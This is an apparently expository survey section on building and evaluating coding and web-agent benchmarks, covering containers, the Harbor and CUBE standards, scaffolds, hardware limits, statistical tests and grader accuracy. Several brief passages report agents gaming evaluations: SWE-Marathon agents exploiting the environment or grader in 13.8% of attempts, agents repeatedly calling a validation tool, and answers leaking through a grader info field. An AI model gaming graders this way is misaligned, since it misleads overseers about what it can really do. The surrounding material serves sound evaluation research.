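Automated installation lets builders include languages whose projects are harder to set up. Li and colleagues used RepoLaunch to create 1,077 tasks in C, C++, C#, Java, Go, JavaScript, TypeScript and Rust, and another 600 about problems specific to Windows. SWE-bench Multilingual, which Yang and colleagues released with SWE-smith, has 300 tasks in nine languages. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) extends automated collection to many languages and, according to *daVinci-Env*, has 32,700 tasks, 7,200 of them in Python. *SWE-Bench++* (2025) covers 11 languages and deliberately includes feature requests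 as well as bugs.

SWE-bench-Live addresses the age of the tasks. It launched with 1,319 Python issues from 93 repositories, all created between January 2024 and April 2025, and its builders planned monthly additions. They run each task's tests several times and drop tasks with inconsistent results. The same agents scored lower on it than on SWE-bench, which the builders interpreted as a sign of overfitting to the older benchmark. But the new tasks come from other repositories and may be harder. *Automated Benchmark Generation for Repository-Level Coding Tasks* (2025) offers a better test, because it compares older and newer tasks within one benchmark. Only one model had a statistically significant drop in score on tasks created after its training data ended.

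*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng and Da, 2025) is meant to test longer work, with problems that may take a professional hours or days. Its 1,865 problems come from 41 repositories, including business applications. People checked every problem and added missing information. One part of the benchmark is public, while a held-out part and a part from commercial code stay private so that developers can't easily train on them. The best score at release was below 45%. Claude Opus 4.5 later scored 55.4% in Claude Code, but that result is about a year old.

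*SWE-Marathon* (2026) has 20 tasks that take an average of 27 million tokens per attempt. In June 2026, leading agents solved fewer than 30% of them. In 13.8% of attempts, the agent tried to exploit the environment or the grader instead of doing the work as intended.

Terminal-Bench covers work that doesn't centre on a repository, such as system administration, security, data processing and machine learning. People wrote and selected its tasks, so it is suitable for testing but too small for much training. *SETA* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) generated 4,567 terminal environments for training. An agent turns a Kaggle notebook, or a question from a site such as Stack Overflow, into a container, an instruction, a solution and tests. Every test must fail in the untouched container and pass after the solution runs.

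One agent writes both the solution and the tests, so both can depend on a requirement that the instruction never mentions. Shen and colleagues therefore had another model examine the tasks that no attempt had solved, and it removed 94 for such flaws. They also had an agent revise existing tasks, making a task harder if the model in training solved it more than half the time and easier if the model never solved it.

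Training on SETA raised Qwen3-8B's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 to 12% in its best run, more than triple the original. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a much stronger model, improved only from 40% to 43%, which could be noise.

### The cost of containers

SWE-smith's container images take up 295 gigabytes for all its tasks, compared with 6 terabytes for SWE-Gym's, because tasks from the same repository share an image. Sharing works less well for real issues, which need different versions of the code and its packages. Speed also matters because reinforcement learning may start more than a hundred environments for each model update.

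*SWE-MiniSandbox* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the container with a private folder. Linux can make a folder look like the whole file system to the programs inside it, so agents on the same machine can't see each other's files. Each folder holds the repository and its Python packages, typically about 100 megabytes, and all the folders share one set of Python installations.

| | Containers | MiniSandbox |
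|---|---|---|
| Storage for SWE-bench Verified | 605 GB | 89 GB |
| Storage for SWE-smith | 295 GB | 13.5 GB |
| Setup time, 128 environments on one machine | 87 s | 20 s |
| Setup time, 256 environments on one machine | 124 s | 116 s |
| Average attempt, 256 environments on one machine | 431 s | 551 s |

The SWE-smith saving may be overstated, because only about 20,000 of its tasks worked with the default installation commands and the rest were dropped from training. With 256 environments, unpacking files overloaded the machine, and attempts took longer than with containers. Spreading the same load over two machines cut setup time to 21 seconds.

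Models trained equally well in MiniSandbox and in containers. Grading differed slightly because the researchers ignored some tests they couldn't get to work. MiniSandbox accepted 11 of one agent's patches that the official containers rejected, which would raise the agent's score by about 2 points. MiniSandbox also runs only on Linux, and it isolates programs less strictly than containers do, which makes it a poor choice for untrusted code. It makes sense to train in MiniSandbox and use containers for the final test.

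### When more tasks help

Larger models keep improving with more training examples after smaller ones level off. In R2E-Gym's experiments, a 14-billion-parameter model stopped improving much after training on about 800 successful attempts, while a 32-billion-parameter one was still improving at 3,200. OpenSWE's results also kept rising, with each doubling of the amount of training bringing roughly the same gain. Drawing examples from more repositories helps too. When Yang and colleagues kept the total at 700 examples but drew them from 4, 25, 50 or 100 repositories, the resolve rate rose with each increase in the number of repositories.

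Adding more tasks of the same kind helps much less. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) trained one model on SWE-Gym and on SWE-smith by the same method, and SWE-smith gave slightly worse results despite having 20 times as many tasks. Yang and colleagues had found SWE-smith better with about 500 examples from each, but they compared their model with published results from a different scaffold. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* concludes that real data is inherently more effective. However, generated issues did no measurable harm in the experiments with issue text, so the weakness is more likely in SWE-smith's bugs, which are often only a few lines long.

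For testing, the quality of tasks matters more than their number. Suppose an agent can resolve 60% of issues, but 10% of a benchmark's tasks reject every correct patch. Its expected score is 0.60 × 0.90 = 54%. With 500 tasks, the standard error is 2.2 points. With 5,000 tasks of the same quality, the standard error falls to 0.7 points, but the expected score is still 6 points too low. The benchmark's builders would do better to check the first 500 tasks than to add another 4,500.

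## Running agents under the same conditions

Before an agent can attempt a benchmark, someone has to write software that connects the two. This software starts the benchmark's servers or containers, puts observations into a form the agent can read, turns the agent's replies into valid actions and collects the grade. Connecting m agents to n benchmarks can require m × n such connections, but only m + n if they all use a shared format.

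Harbor, a framework that grew out of Terminal-Bench, supported 22 agents and more than 80 benchmarks in May 2026. Connecting each agent to each benchmark separately would take at least 22 × 80 = 1,760 connections, compared with 22 + 80 = 102 through Harbor. A shared format also makes comparisons fairer, because two teams that each write their own connection to a benchmark can easily use different prompts, time limits or software versions.

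### CUBE's four layers

CUBE, the packaging standard that Lacoste and colleagues proposed in March 2026, has four layers.

| Layer | What it covers | For WebArena |
|---|---|---|
| Task | resetting, acting in and grading one task | one request on the shopping site |
| Benchmark | listing and starting tasks, and running servers that tasks share | the shop, forum and GitLab servers |
| Package | installation, hardware needs and self-tests | memory, disk space and free network ports |
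| Registry | a public catalogue of benchmarks | licence, number of tasks, and a warning about cloned websites |

The calls for one episode might look like this, with an invented task and search:

```
cube/tasks                            a list of tasks
cube/spawn      "shop-27", seed 7     the address of the new task
cube/reset                            the first observation
tools/list                            click, fill, search, ...
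tools/call      search("red kettle")  the search results
cube/evaluate                         observation, reward, terminated, truncated, info
cube/close
```

The calls that begin with `tools` come from the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard that lets a language model find out which tools are available and call them. MCP does not define episodes or rewards, so CUBE adds Gym's reset and grading. CUBE also keeps an ordinary `step` call for agents that need one.

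MCP's `tools/call` also removes the waiting described in the first section, because it doesn't block the agent as Gym's `step` does. An agent that needs three web searches of three seconds each can start them together and have the results in about three seconds instead of nine. Blocking also limits what agents can do in benchmarks such as GAIA-2, which requires them to manage several long-running operations at once, because an agent waiting for one operation can't respond to the others.

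CUBE's `info` field can contain the correct answer or the grader's source code, so that a model analysing failed episodes can find out what went wrong. A scaffold that copied the whole field into the prompt would give the agent the answer.

Each package must also include a few test tasks and a scripted agent that always solves them. Anyone can run the script and check that the reward reaches 1.0, without paying for a language model. Further tests check that repeated resets produce the same state and that tasks running in parallel don't affect one another.

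Only nine benchmarks used the CUBE standard when Lacoste and colleagues described it. They acknowledge that platform developers have little reason to support a standard that few benchmarks use, and that benchmark builders have little reason to adopt one that few platforms support. They plan to write connectors for existing platforms themselves, but if few others adopt the standard, CUBE will only add another format to support.

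### Harbor's task format and parity experiments

A Harbor task has an instruction, an environment, tests and a solution. The repair of `dates.py` from the first section would need roughly these files:

```
instruction.md    the complaint about 29 February 2028
Dockerfile        how to build the container with the booking program
test.sh           the hidden tests, including February 2100
solve.sh          a correct repair
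task.toml         settings for the task
```

The solution shows that the task is possible and that the tests accept at least one correct answer. To connect an existing benchmark, a contributor writes an adapter, a program that converts the benchmark's tasks into this format. When Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) check adapters in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, all the supplied solutions should pass, but some can't. On GSO, a benchmark about making programs faster, 13 of 102 solutions failed because their running times varied too much.

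A parity experiment compares the adapted benchmark with the original. The same agent attempts both, normally three times each, with the same model, tools, prompts and settings. The adapter passes if the two average scores agree within their standard errors, which are s/√k for k runs whose scores have standard deviation s.

Suppose the original scores 40, 42 and 44% in three runs, and the adapted version scores 39, 40 and 41%. The averages are 42 and 40%, with standard errors of 1.15 and 0.58 points. The difference of 2 points has a standard error of √(1.15² + 0.58²) = 1.29, so it could easily be chance and the adapter would probably pass. But with so few runs, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about −2 to 6 points. Passing therefore rules out a large error in the adapter, but not a shift of a few points.

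Some parity experiments also use very few tasks. The one for CyberGym, a security benchmark, used 10 of 1,507. Even an adapter that passes both checks can be faulty. For GAIA-2, all 800 solutions passed, and the adapter was also compared with the original on 100 tasks. But reviewers later examined four of the tasks and found that the adapter never triggered the simulated events the grader was waiting for, so every attempt timed out.

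Shi and colleagues list finished or approved adapters for SWE-Gym, MLGym-Bench and OSWorld, but not for WebArena. Harbor gives each task its own container, whereas WebArena's tasks share a set of servers. Lacoste and colleagues had pointed out this limitation, and CUBE's benchmark layer is meant to overcome it.

### OpenEnv, NeMo Gym and AgentBeats

Several other frameworks offer a common interface. The table shows their coverage in March 2026, as counted by Lacoste and colleagues, who were promoting their own standard.

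| Framework | Developer | Main purpose | How an agent connects | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEnv | Meta and Hugging Face | creating and sharing training environments | Gym-style calls over the web, or MCP | over 30 environments |
| NeMo Gym | NVIDIA | collecting training episodes on many machines | tool calls in OpenAI's format | over 40 environments |
| AgentBeats | a team at UC Berkeley | evaluations and competitions | messages from a judge agent | over 250 benchmarks |

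OpenEnv is closest to the original Gym. It includes wrappers for BrowserGym's versions of WebArena, VisualWebArena and WorkArena, but users have to set up the shared servers themselves. NeMo Gym separates the scaffold, the environment and the model, so users can add machines for whichever is slowing training.

AgentBeats turns each benchmark into a judge agent, which gives tasks to the agent under test and grades the results. The two agents communicate through MCP and A2A, a protocol for messages between agents, so a new agent needs to support only those protocols. AgentBeats' count includes static question sets as well as interactive environments, so it isn't directly comparable with the other two counts.

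Harbor is probably the easiest place to start for testing a coding agent, because it runs complete products such as Claude Code and Codex. OpenEnv and NeMo Gym are better suited to training.

### Choosing the scaffold

Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues got at most 6.9% on AssistantBench with GenericAgent, their general scaffold, while the top system on the benchmark's own leaderboard scored 27%. The standard error of the lower score is 2.2 points, so chance can't explain the gap. But the two systems may have used different models, so it is unclear how much of the gap came from the scaffold.

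A comparison of scaffolds is cleaner when they all run the same model. In *Polar*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, on SWE-bench Verified in four scaffolds. They then trained a separate copy of the model in each scaffold on 293 SWE-Gym tasks. Their software sits between the scaffold and the model and records every exchange, so they didn't have to modify the scaffolds for training.

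| Scaffold | Resolve rate before training (%) | After training in that scaffold (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 3.8 | 26.4 |
| Claude Code | 29.8 | 34.6 |
| Pi | 34.2 | 40.4 |
| Qwen Code | 34.6 | 35.2 |

The untrained model did about nine times as well in Qwen Code as in Codex. Xu and colleagues think this is because Codex's tool format was unfamiliar to the model. The large gain from a fairly short training run supports this explanation, since the model could evidently already repair the bugs.

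Larger models can have the same problem. Bjarnason and colleagues ran Devstral-2, which has 123 billion parameters, ten times in each of two scaffolds. It averaged 63.5% in their own minimal scaffold and 34.9% in R2E-Gym's. Liu and Han found that none of three popular scaffolds was consistently best, so gaps this large may mean that a particular model and scaffold don't work well together.

Shi and colleagues estimated how much the model and the scaffold each affected performance across 54 benchmarks. The gap between the best and worst of eight models was about five times the gap between the best and worst of four scaffolds. But the models varied widely in strength, from GPT-5 nano to Claude Opus 4.6, and the scaffold would matter relatively more among models of similar strength.

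Whether to use one scaffold for every model depends on what the evaluation is meant to measure. A common scaffold keeps the conditions equal, but it may suit one model much better than another. Running each model in its developer's own scaffold is closer to how people use it, but the score reflects both the model and the scaffold. If the budget allows, it's best to do both, because a ranking that holds in both setups is much more convincing. A company choosing an agent to deploy should test the exact combination of model and scaffold it plans to use.

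### Tools, budgets and network access

Scaffolds also differ in their tools. Terminus-2, the common scaffold in Shi and colleagues' experiments, gives the model only a command line, with no built-in tools for images or the web. On Harbor-Index, a selection of 82 hard tasks, agents ran out of time in 42% of attempts with Terminus-2 and 26% with scaffolds such as Codex and Claude Code. Some benchmarks don't specify the tools. WebArena, for example, lets whoever builds the agent choose the browser controls, so a report of a WebArena score should list the controls used. BrowserGym suggests a set of actions, a step limit and a number of seeds for each of its benchmarks.

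A step limit has the same effect on fast and slow computers, but it favours scaffolds that pack several actions into one step. A time limit is closer to what a user cares about, but it penalises a model whose servers are busy. Anthropic noticed that success rates changed with the time of day, probably for this reason, though it hasn't measured the effect formally. Agents being compared should therefore run during the same period, ideally on several days.

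Terminal-Bench 4.0 gives agents eight hours for each task, and leading models now rarely or never run out of time. With a limit this long, the benchmark measures what agents can do but not how efficiently they do it, so the results should include the cost. In the leaderboard runs, Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens and Claude Opus 5 used 6.5 billion.

Network access can raise or lower a score. An agent may find a published solution online, and Terminal-Bench removed two tasks because their solutions were public. Web searches can also mislead an agent, and Shi and colleagues saw Gemini models replace correct answers with wrong ones after reading conflicting information online. Without any access, however, an agent may be unable to install the packages it needs. For coding tasks, a sensible compromise is to allow access only to package servers.

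### Memory and processing power

As the first section mentioned, Anthropic found that hardware limits alone can change a Terminal-Bench score by 6 points. Anthropic had noticed that its scores didn't match the official leaderboard. Its system stopped a container the moment it used more memory than the task specified, while the leaderboard's system let containers exceed the limit briefly. Anthropic then ran the same Claude model at six resource levels. The table shows three of them.

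| Resources | Tasks that failed through infrastructure errors | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| exactly as specified | 5.8% | baseline |
| three times as much | 2.1% | no significant change |
| no limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

With up to three times the specified resources, the extra memory mostly prevented crashes in episodes that would have failed anyway. Beyond that, it let agents succeed with previously impossible methods. In one task that involves fitting a statistical model, some AI models start by installing several large data-science packages, and with little memory the container crashes before they have written any code. Others write the mathematics themselves using Python's standard library, which needs far less memory. The memory limit therefore affects which AI model scores higher.

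On SWE-bench, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points, since repairing a bug usually needs fewer resources.

Anthropic recommends setting both a guaranteed amount of memory and a higher limit at which the container stops, chosen so that scores at the two levels differ by no more than noise. Terminal-Bench 4.0 set its limits this way. Anthropic also advises being sceptical of leads below 3 points unless the hardware settings are known and match.

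### Seeds, resets and task order

Two agents should get the same seeds so that a WorkArena task, for example, involves the same product for both. The model's output still varies from run to run, even at a temperature of 0, where the model always chooses the most probable next token. Tiny differences in how the hardware carries out and groups calculations can change a token. At temperature 0, Qwen3-32B's scores over ten runs in R2E-Gym's scaffold ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%.

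Bjarnason and colleagues traced one such case. In two runs on the same Django issue, the model wrote the same first 93 tokens, then continued with "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. The first run searched a single file and inserted the new code in the wrong place. The second searched the whole directory and resolved the issue.

Temperature 0 can also make an agent worse. DeepSWE-preview, a model trained for software engineering, averaged 31.4% at its usual temperature and 20.4% at 0. It's better to use the developer's recommended temperature and repeat the run.

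Resets matter most when tasks share a server. If two agents use the same WebArena shop at once, one may add a kettle to the cart while the other is about to check out, and the second agent then orders a kettle that wasn't part of its task. Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues call this an agent collision. AgentLab, their package for running experiments, avoids it by testing agents one after another and resetting the servers in between.

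Even when only one agent is running, its earlier tasks can affect its later ones. If one task is to post a product review and another is to count that product's reviews, the correct count depends on which task runs first. BrowserGym therefore supplies a list of which tasks must run before others, and AgentLab follows it. This limits WebArena to two to four tasks in parallel, whereas a laptop can run up to 20 at once on benchmarks without such dependencies. In the 2024 experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet took an average of 6.8 steps per WebArena task. At about 12 seconds per step, 812 tasks take a little over 18 hours one at a time, or between four and five hours with four in parallel. Using several copies of the servers would be faster but cost more.

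### Records and reruns

AgentLab saves every observation, prompt and action, and a viewer called AgentXRay displays them step by step. AgentLab also records the date, the operating system, and the versions of the benchmark and software packages. Users can add their results to a shared journal, and the leaderboard can show the range of scores from attempts to reproduce a result.

A user can run AgentLab's ReproducibilityAgent to find out why a score has changed. It repeats the actions from an old episode with the same seed and shows how the new prompts differ from the old ones. If the same click now leads to a different page, the site has changed. If the pages are identical, the model more likely changed. The comparison is most useful for the first few steps, because the old actions may no longer make sense after the first difference.

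AgentLab automatically restarts tasks interrupted by a system error, up to three times. This is reasonable when a server didn't respond, but the evaluator mustn't restart ordinary failures. An agent with a 30% chance of success on each attempt would complete 76% of its tasks (1 − 0.7⁴) if it could retry each failed task up to three times. The evaluator should decide before the run how to treat unclear cases, such as a container that crashes because the agent used too much memory, and apply the same rule to every agent.

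Results also depend on the version of the benchmark. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of Terminal-Bench 2.0's 89 tasks. Fixing them raised scores by up to 12 points, although the ranking of 19 agents hardly changed. A new agent tested on the fixed tasks could therefore look much better than it is when compared with an older agent's score on the original tasks. Since version 4.0, Terminal-Bench's version numbers have shown whether old scores still apply. If the first number changes, the agents need to be run again. If the second changes, the saved results need to be graded again. If only the third changes, the old scores still apply.

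### Testing whether a lead is real

In the 2024 experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 36.2% of WebArena's 812 tasks and GPT-4o completed 31.4%. The standard error of a success rate p over N independent tasks is √(p(1 − p)/N), which gives 1.7 points for Claude and 1.6 for GPT-4o. A simple test divides the difference by its own standard error:

z = (36.2 − 31.4) / √(1.7² + 1.6²) = 4.8 / 2.3 ≈ 2.1

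If the two agents were equally good, a difference at least this large in either direction would occur about 4% of the time. Claude's lead is therefore barely significant at the usual 5% level.

But the tasks aren't independent, because they come from only 241 templates. An agent that can't work out how to copy a repository on GitLab will probably fail every task that requires it. If tasks from the same template always succeeded or failed together, the experiment would have only 241 independent results. The standard errors would rise to about 3.1 and 3.0 points, and z would fall to 4.8/4.3 ≈ 1.1. A difference that large would occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

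The truth is probably between these extremes. Let ρ be the correlation between the results of two tasks from the same template, from 0 for unrelated results to 1 for identical ones. With an average of 812/241 = 3.37 tasks per template, the effective number of independent tasks is approximately

N_eff = 812 / (1 + 2.37ρ)

| ρ | Effective number of tasks | z | Probability of such a difference by chance |
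|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 812 | 2.0 | 4% |
| 0.25 | 510 | 1.6 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 372 | 1.4 | 17% |
| 1 | 241 | 1.1 | 26% |

The first row has 2.0 instead of 2.1 because it uses unrounded standard errors. Even a modest correlation would make the result insignificant in this test.

### Paired tests

The simple test also ignores the fact that both agents attempted the same tasks. Some tasks are easy for both and some are impossible for both, and neither kind helps to show which agent is better. A paired test uses only the tasks on which the agents differed. If b is the number of tasks that only Claude completed and c the number that only GPT-4o completed, then

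z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

Claude completed about 294 tasks and GPT-4o about 255, so b − c is 39. The success rates alone don't reveal b + c. Here are three possibilities:

| Both succeeded | Only Claude (b) | Only GPT-4o (c) | Both failed | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 92 | 202 | 163 | 355 | 2.0 |
| 155 | 139 | 100 | 418 | 2.5 |
| 215 | 79 | 40 | 478 | 3.6 |

In the first row, the agents' results are unrelated, so pairing makes no difference. In the last row, they mostly succeed on the same tasks, so the same 39-task lead is much stronger evidence. Pairing usually helps because agents tend to fail on the same tasks.

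A test can take both pairing and templates into account. For each template j, count +1 for every task that only Claude completed and −1 for every task that only GPT-4o completed, and call the total Dⱼ. Then

z = ΣDⱼ / √(ΣDⱼ²)

Five tasks that only Claude completed add 25 under the square root if they share a template, but 5 if each comes from a different template. A lead that comes from a few templates is therefore weaker evidence. If every template had only one task, the formula would be the same as the paired test above. Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues released the full records of their experiment, so anyone can do this calculation for Claude and GPT-4o. Without it, Claude's lead on WebArena remains plausible but uncertain.

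### How many runs to do

Repeating a run reduces the noise from the agent's own randomness. Suppose σ is the standard deviation of an agent's score between identical runs, and δ is the smallest difference worth detecting. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% level, each agent needs about

n = 2σ² × (1.96 + 0.84)² / δ²

runs. The median σ in Bjarnason and colleagues' experiments was 1.5 points. Detecting a 5-point difference then takes two runs per agent, a 2-point difference takes nine, and a 1-point difference takes 36.

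More runs don't make up for having too few tasks. DeepSWE-preview averaged 34.4% in R2E-Gym's scaffold, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. The standard error for a single run on 500 tasks is about 2.1 points, which includes both the agent's randomness and the luck of which tasks are in the benchmark. Task selection therefore contributes √(2.1² − 1.5²), or about 1.5 points. Averaging ten runs reduces the error from the agent's randomness from 1.5 to 0.5 points but leaves the error from task selection unchanged. Repeated runs can thus measure an agent's success rate on these 500 issues precisely, but its success rate on other issues of the same kind remains less certain.

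### One success or success every time

Repeated runs also show how reliable an agent is. Pass@k, which the section on SWE-Gym introduced, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If an agent succeeded in c of m attempts at a task, the estimates for that task are

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With six successes in ten attempts and k = 3, pass@3 is 1 − 4/120 = 97% and pass^3 is 20/120 = 17%. The benchmark's score is the average over all tasks.

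| Agent on SWE-bench Verified | One attempt | At least one of five | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym's scaffold | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |
| Devstral-2 in the minimal scaffold | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% |

If DeepSWE-preview had the same 34.4% chance of solving each task, it would solve 88% of tasks at least once in five attempts and 0.5% all five times. The real figures are much closer together because the agent solves some tasks nearly every time and others almost never.

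Two agents with the same best score can also differ greatly in reliability. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, describes a task where the best runs of a Claude Opus model and a Qwen model both scored 0.80, but Qwen's other runs didn't reproduce that result. Results varied most on tasks involving several applications, where an early difference has more chances to affect later steps.

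Pass@k is the better measure when a reliable check, such as a complete set of tests, can identify a successful attempt. Pass^k matters more when nobody checks the results, as when an agent processes customers' refunds on its own. By pass^k, Devstral-2 is dependable on about half of the tasks, although it solves nearly two thirds in a typical run.

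## Checking that the grader is right

A grader's false-negative rate is the share of successful attempts that it rejects, and its false-positive rate is the share of failed attempts that it accepts. Many papers report precision and recall instead. Precision is the share of accepted attempts that succeeded. Recall is the share of successful attempts that the grader accepts, or 1 minus the false-negative rate.

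| Grader | Typical false negative | Typical false positive |
|---|---|---|
| Answer matching | a correct answer in an unexpected format | a wrong answer that contains the expected text |
| State check | a valid route that leaves different traces | a state that an earlier episode left behind |
| Unit tests | a working patch without the function name the tests expect | a partial fix, where the tests barely cover the request |
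| Metric script | good work in the wrong file format | a score inflated by access to the test data |
| Model judge | a success that falls short of an overly strict reading of the task | a failure with a convincing final message |

A metric script usually calculates the right number, and the errors come from how the agent obtained its result, for example by calling MLGym's `validate` repeatedly. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) describes a benchmark that keeps the test set away from the agent. A separate agent calculates the score with a standard script, and another checks every episode for attempts to game the evaluation. The researchers compared this auditing agent's judgements with people's before relying on it.

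### Rules and model judges on the web

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compared experts' verdicts on 1,302 episodes by web agents with those of 12 model judges. None of the judges had a precision above 70%, so at least 30% of the episodes each one accepted were failures. The benchmarks' own rule-based graders had a precision of 83.8% but a recall of only 55.9%, which means they rejected 44% of the successful episodes.

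Xue and colleagues later tested their own judge, WebJudge, on the same episodes. The table compares the rules with WebJudge running on the model o4-mini. All figures are percentages. WorkArena++ contains WorkArena's longer workflows.

| Benchmark | Rules: precision | Rules: recall | WebJudge: precision | WebJudge: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WorkArena | 100.0 | 91.9 | 100.0 | 54.1 |
| WorkArena++ | 83.3 | 38.5 | 90.0 | 17.3 |
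| VisualWebArena | 85.2 | 58.2 | 74.5 | 51.9 |
| WebArena | 79.0 | 53.8 | 81.2 | 58.0 |
| AssistantBench | 25.0 | 12.5 | 100.0 | 25.0 |

The number of real successes is the number of accepted episodes times precision, divided by recall. On WebArena, the agents' true success rate was therefore about 0.790/0.538 = 1.47 times the rate measured by the rules. On WorkArena it was 1.09 times as high, probably because WorkArena's graders can look up the values they need in the database. The AssistantBench figures mean little because they appear to come from only eight successful episodes.

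Newer judges produce fewer false positives. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports a false-positive rate of 8% for its Universal Verifier on one set of human-labelled episodes. Running the older WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web judges on GPT-5.2 improved them only modestly, which suggests that a judge's design matters as well as its model.

*VeriCUA* (2026) describes a verifier that explores the application before deciding what to check. On AndroidWorld, a benchmark of phone tasks, its false-positive rate was 7.7%, compared with 15.4% for an ordinary model judge. The ordinary judge's rate was higher on OSWorld, at 27.9%. The verifier gave no verdict on 18% of the AndroidWorld attempts. Someone selecting training examples can discard these, but a benchmark needs a rule for scoring them, and counting them as failures adds false negatives.

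### WebArena Verified

In *WebArena Verified*, El hattami, Thakkar and colleagues (2025) kept WebArena's websites but audited all 812 tasks. They clarified ambiguous instructions, repaired faulty evaluations and replaced the graders. The table summarises the changes listed in ServiceNow's *Data Schema Changes*.

| WebArena | WebArena Verified |
|---|---|
| looks for certain text in the answer, or asks a model whether the answer matches | compares the fields of a structured answer |
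| inspects elements of a web page for the requested change | looks for the request that made the change |
| checks the address of the final page | checks the page requests and the kind of task the agent reports having done |

The new grader converts dates, currencies and similar values to a common form before comparing answers. If a task asks for monthly order counts, the grader treats "Jan" and "January" as the same.

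The structured answer also prevents some false positives. ServiceNow's *Welcome to WebArena-Verified* gives the example of a task that requires finding a value on a page. Under the original rules, an agent could pass by opening the page without reading the value. Such an agent now fails, because it has to state whether it retrieved data, changed something or only navigated, and return any data it found.

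The workshop abstract reports that false negatives fell by about 11% for the one agent tested. It doesn't give the rates before and after, so the drop could be 11 percentage points or 11% of the original false negatives.

WebArena Verified also saves the traffic between browser and server, so if someone finds a fault in a grader, users can regrade old episodes without restarting the websites.

The hard subset has two published sizes. The December 2025 workshop abstract describes 137 tasks that cut the cost of an evaluation by 83%, which is exactly the reduction in the number of tasks (1 − 137/812). The current release contains 258 tasks, according to both ServiceNow's *WebArena-Verified* (2026) and the documentation. That is 68% fewer than the full 812, but the saving in cost is probably smaller because hard tasks take more steps. Scores on the two versions of the subset aren't comparable.

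To choose the 258 tasks, ServiceNow's *Hard Subset* estimated each task's difficulty from the episodes of eight agents and took at most three tasks from each category on a single site. It added all 48 tasks that involve several sites and left out tasks that use only the map because of contamination. Tasks that agents fail are more likely to have faulty graders, so any remaining errors may be more common in this subset than in the full set.

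### When the network check rejects a valid route

Checking network requests can cause new false negatives. In *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*, Chow, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built an agent that writes a program and runs it against the websites' APIs. The program can create the right forum post without sending the request that a browser sends when someone submits the form. WebArena Verified's grader checks for that request, so it would reject the post.

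Browser agents can run into the same problem. In an example from ServiceNow's *Network Event-Based Evaluation*, the agent has to open a product page, and the grader requires the agent to reach it from the search results. An agent that reached the page through a category menu would fail. This requirement makes sense if the task is to use the search function, but if the user only wants the product page, it fails agents that did what was asked.

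Chow and colleagues went back to grading answers and the final state of the site. They also judged that, even after WebArena Verified's audit, 42 of the 623 single-site tasks were ambiguous, underspecified or impossible to complete reliably. They dropped these and the tasks that span several sites, which left 581.

Results on WebArena Verified don't all cover the same tasks. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) reports a score of 73.9% on all 812. Kim and colleagues used 789, because they couldn't download the Wikipedia data that the other 23 need. Chow and colleagues' best result was 476 of 581 tasks, or 81.9%, but 476 successes would be only 58.6% of 812. A percentage should be reported with the number of tasks and the grader used.

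### The audit of WebArena-Lite

Gan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, examined how often the original WebArena graders reject a successful episode. They ran GPT-5.5 on WebArena-Lite, a selection of 165 tasks, and reviewed the site state, screenshots and final answer for every episode that the grader rejected. They changed a verdict only if this evidence showed that the agent had completed the task, for example by giving a correct answer in another format. In one episode, the agent entered the dates for a sales report but never ran it. The episode remained a failure, although the agent's notes described substantial progress.

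In the best of four settings, the grader accepted 51 of 165 episodes, or 30.9%. The reviewers found 12 correct episodes among the 114 rejected ones. That makes 63 successes, or 38.2% of all episodes, and the grader missed 19% of those successes.

All four settings included a memory aid, and two added written guidance on how to carry out the task.

| Setting | Accepted by the grader | Successes after review | Share missed |
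|---|---|---|---|
| 15 steps | 49 | 58 | 15.5% |
| 15 steps, with guidance | 49 | 61 | 19.7% |
| 25 steps | 43 | 57 | 24.6% |
| 25 steps, with guidance | 51 | 63 | 19.0% |

The grader's errors also distorted comparisons between settings. Without guidance, raising the limit from 15 to 25 steps appeared to reduce successes by six, but the difference was only one after the review. At 15 steps, guidance did not change the original score but added three successes after the review. Neither of the corrected gains from guidance was statistically significant.

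Gan and colleagues reviewed only rejected episodes, so their correction could only raise the score. Nobody counted the false positives among the 51 accepted episodes. In AgentRewardBench, the rules for WebArena had a precision of 79%. At the same precision, about 11 of the 51 would be failures. Adding the 12 wrongly rejected episodes to the remaining 40 would give 52 successes, or 31.5%, which is closer to the original score of 30.9% than to the corrected 38.2%. AgentRewardBench used different agents, so the real number of false positives could be much lower, but the corrected count of 63 successes is best treated as an upper estimate.

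### Correcting a success rate

If both error rates are known, a user can correct the reported success rate. Let p be the true success rate, q the reported one, a the false-negative rate and b the false-positive rate. The grader accepts most of the completed tasks and some of the others:

q = p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b

Solving for p gives

p = (q − b) / (1 − a − b)

For the best WebArena-Lite setting, assuming no false positives, p = 0.309/(1 − 0.19) = 38%. With 11 false positives, a = 12/52 = 0.231 and b = 11/113 = 0.097, so p = (0.309 − 0.097)/(1 − 0.231 − 0.097) = 31.5%, which matches the count above.

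False positives matter most when an agent is weak. The ordinary model judge that *VeriCUA* tested on OSWorld had a recall of 75% and a false-positive rate of 27.9%. If an agent completed none of its tasks, this judge would still give it about 28%. If it completed 30%, the judge would report

0.30 × 0.75 + 0.70 × 0.279 = 42%

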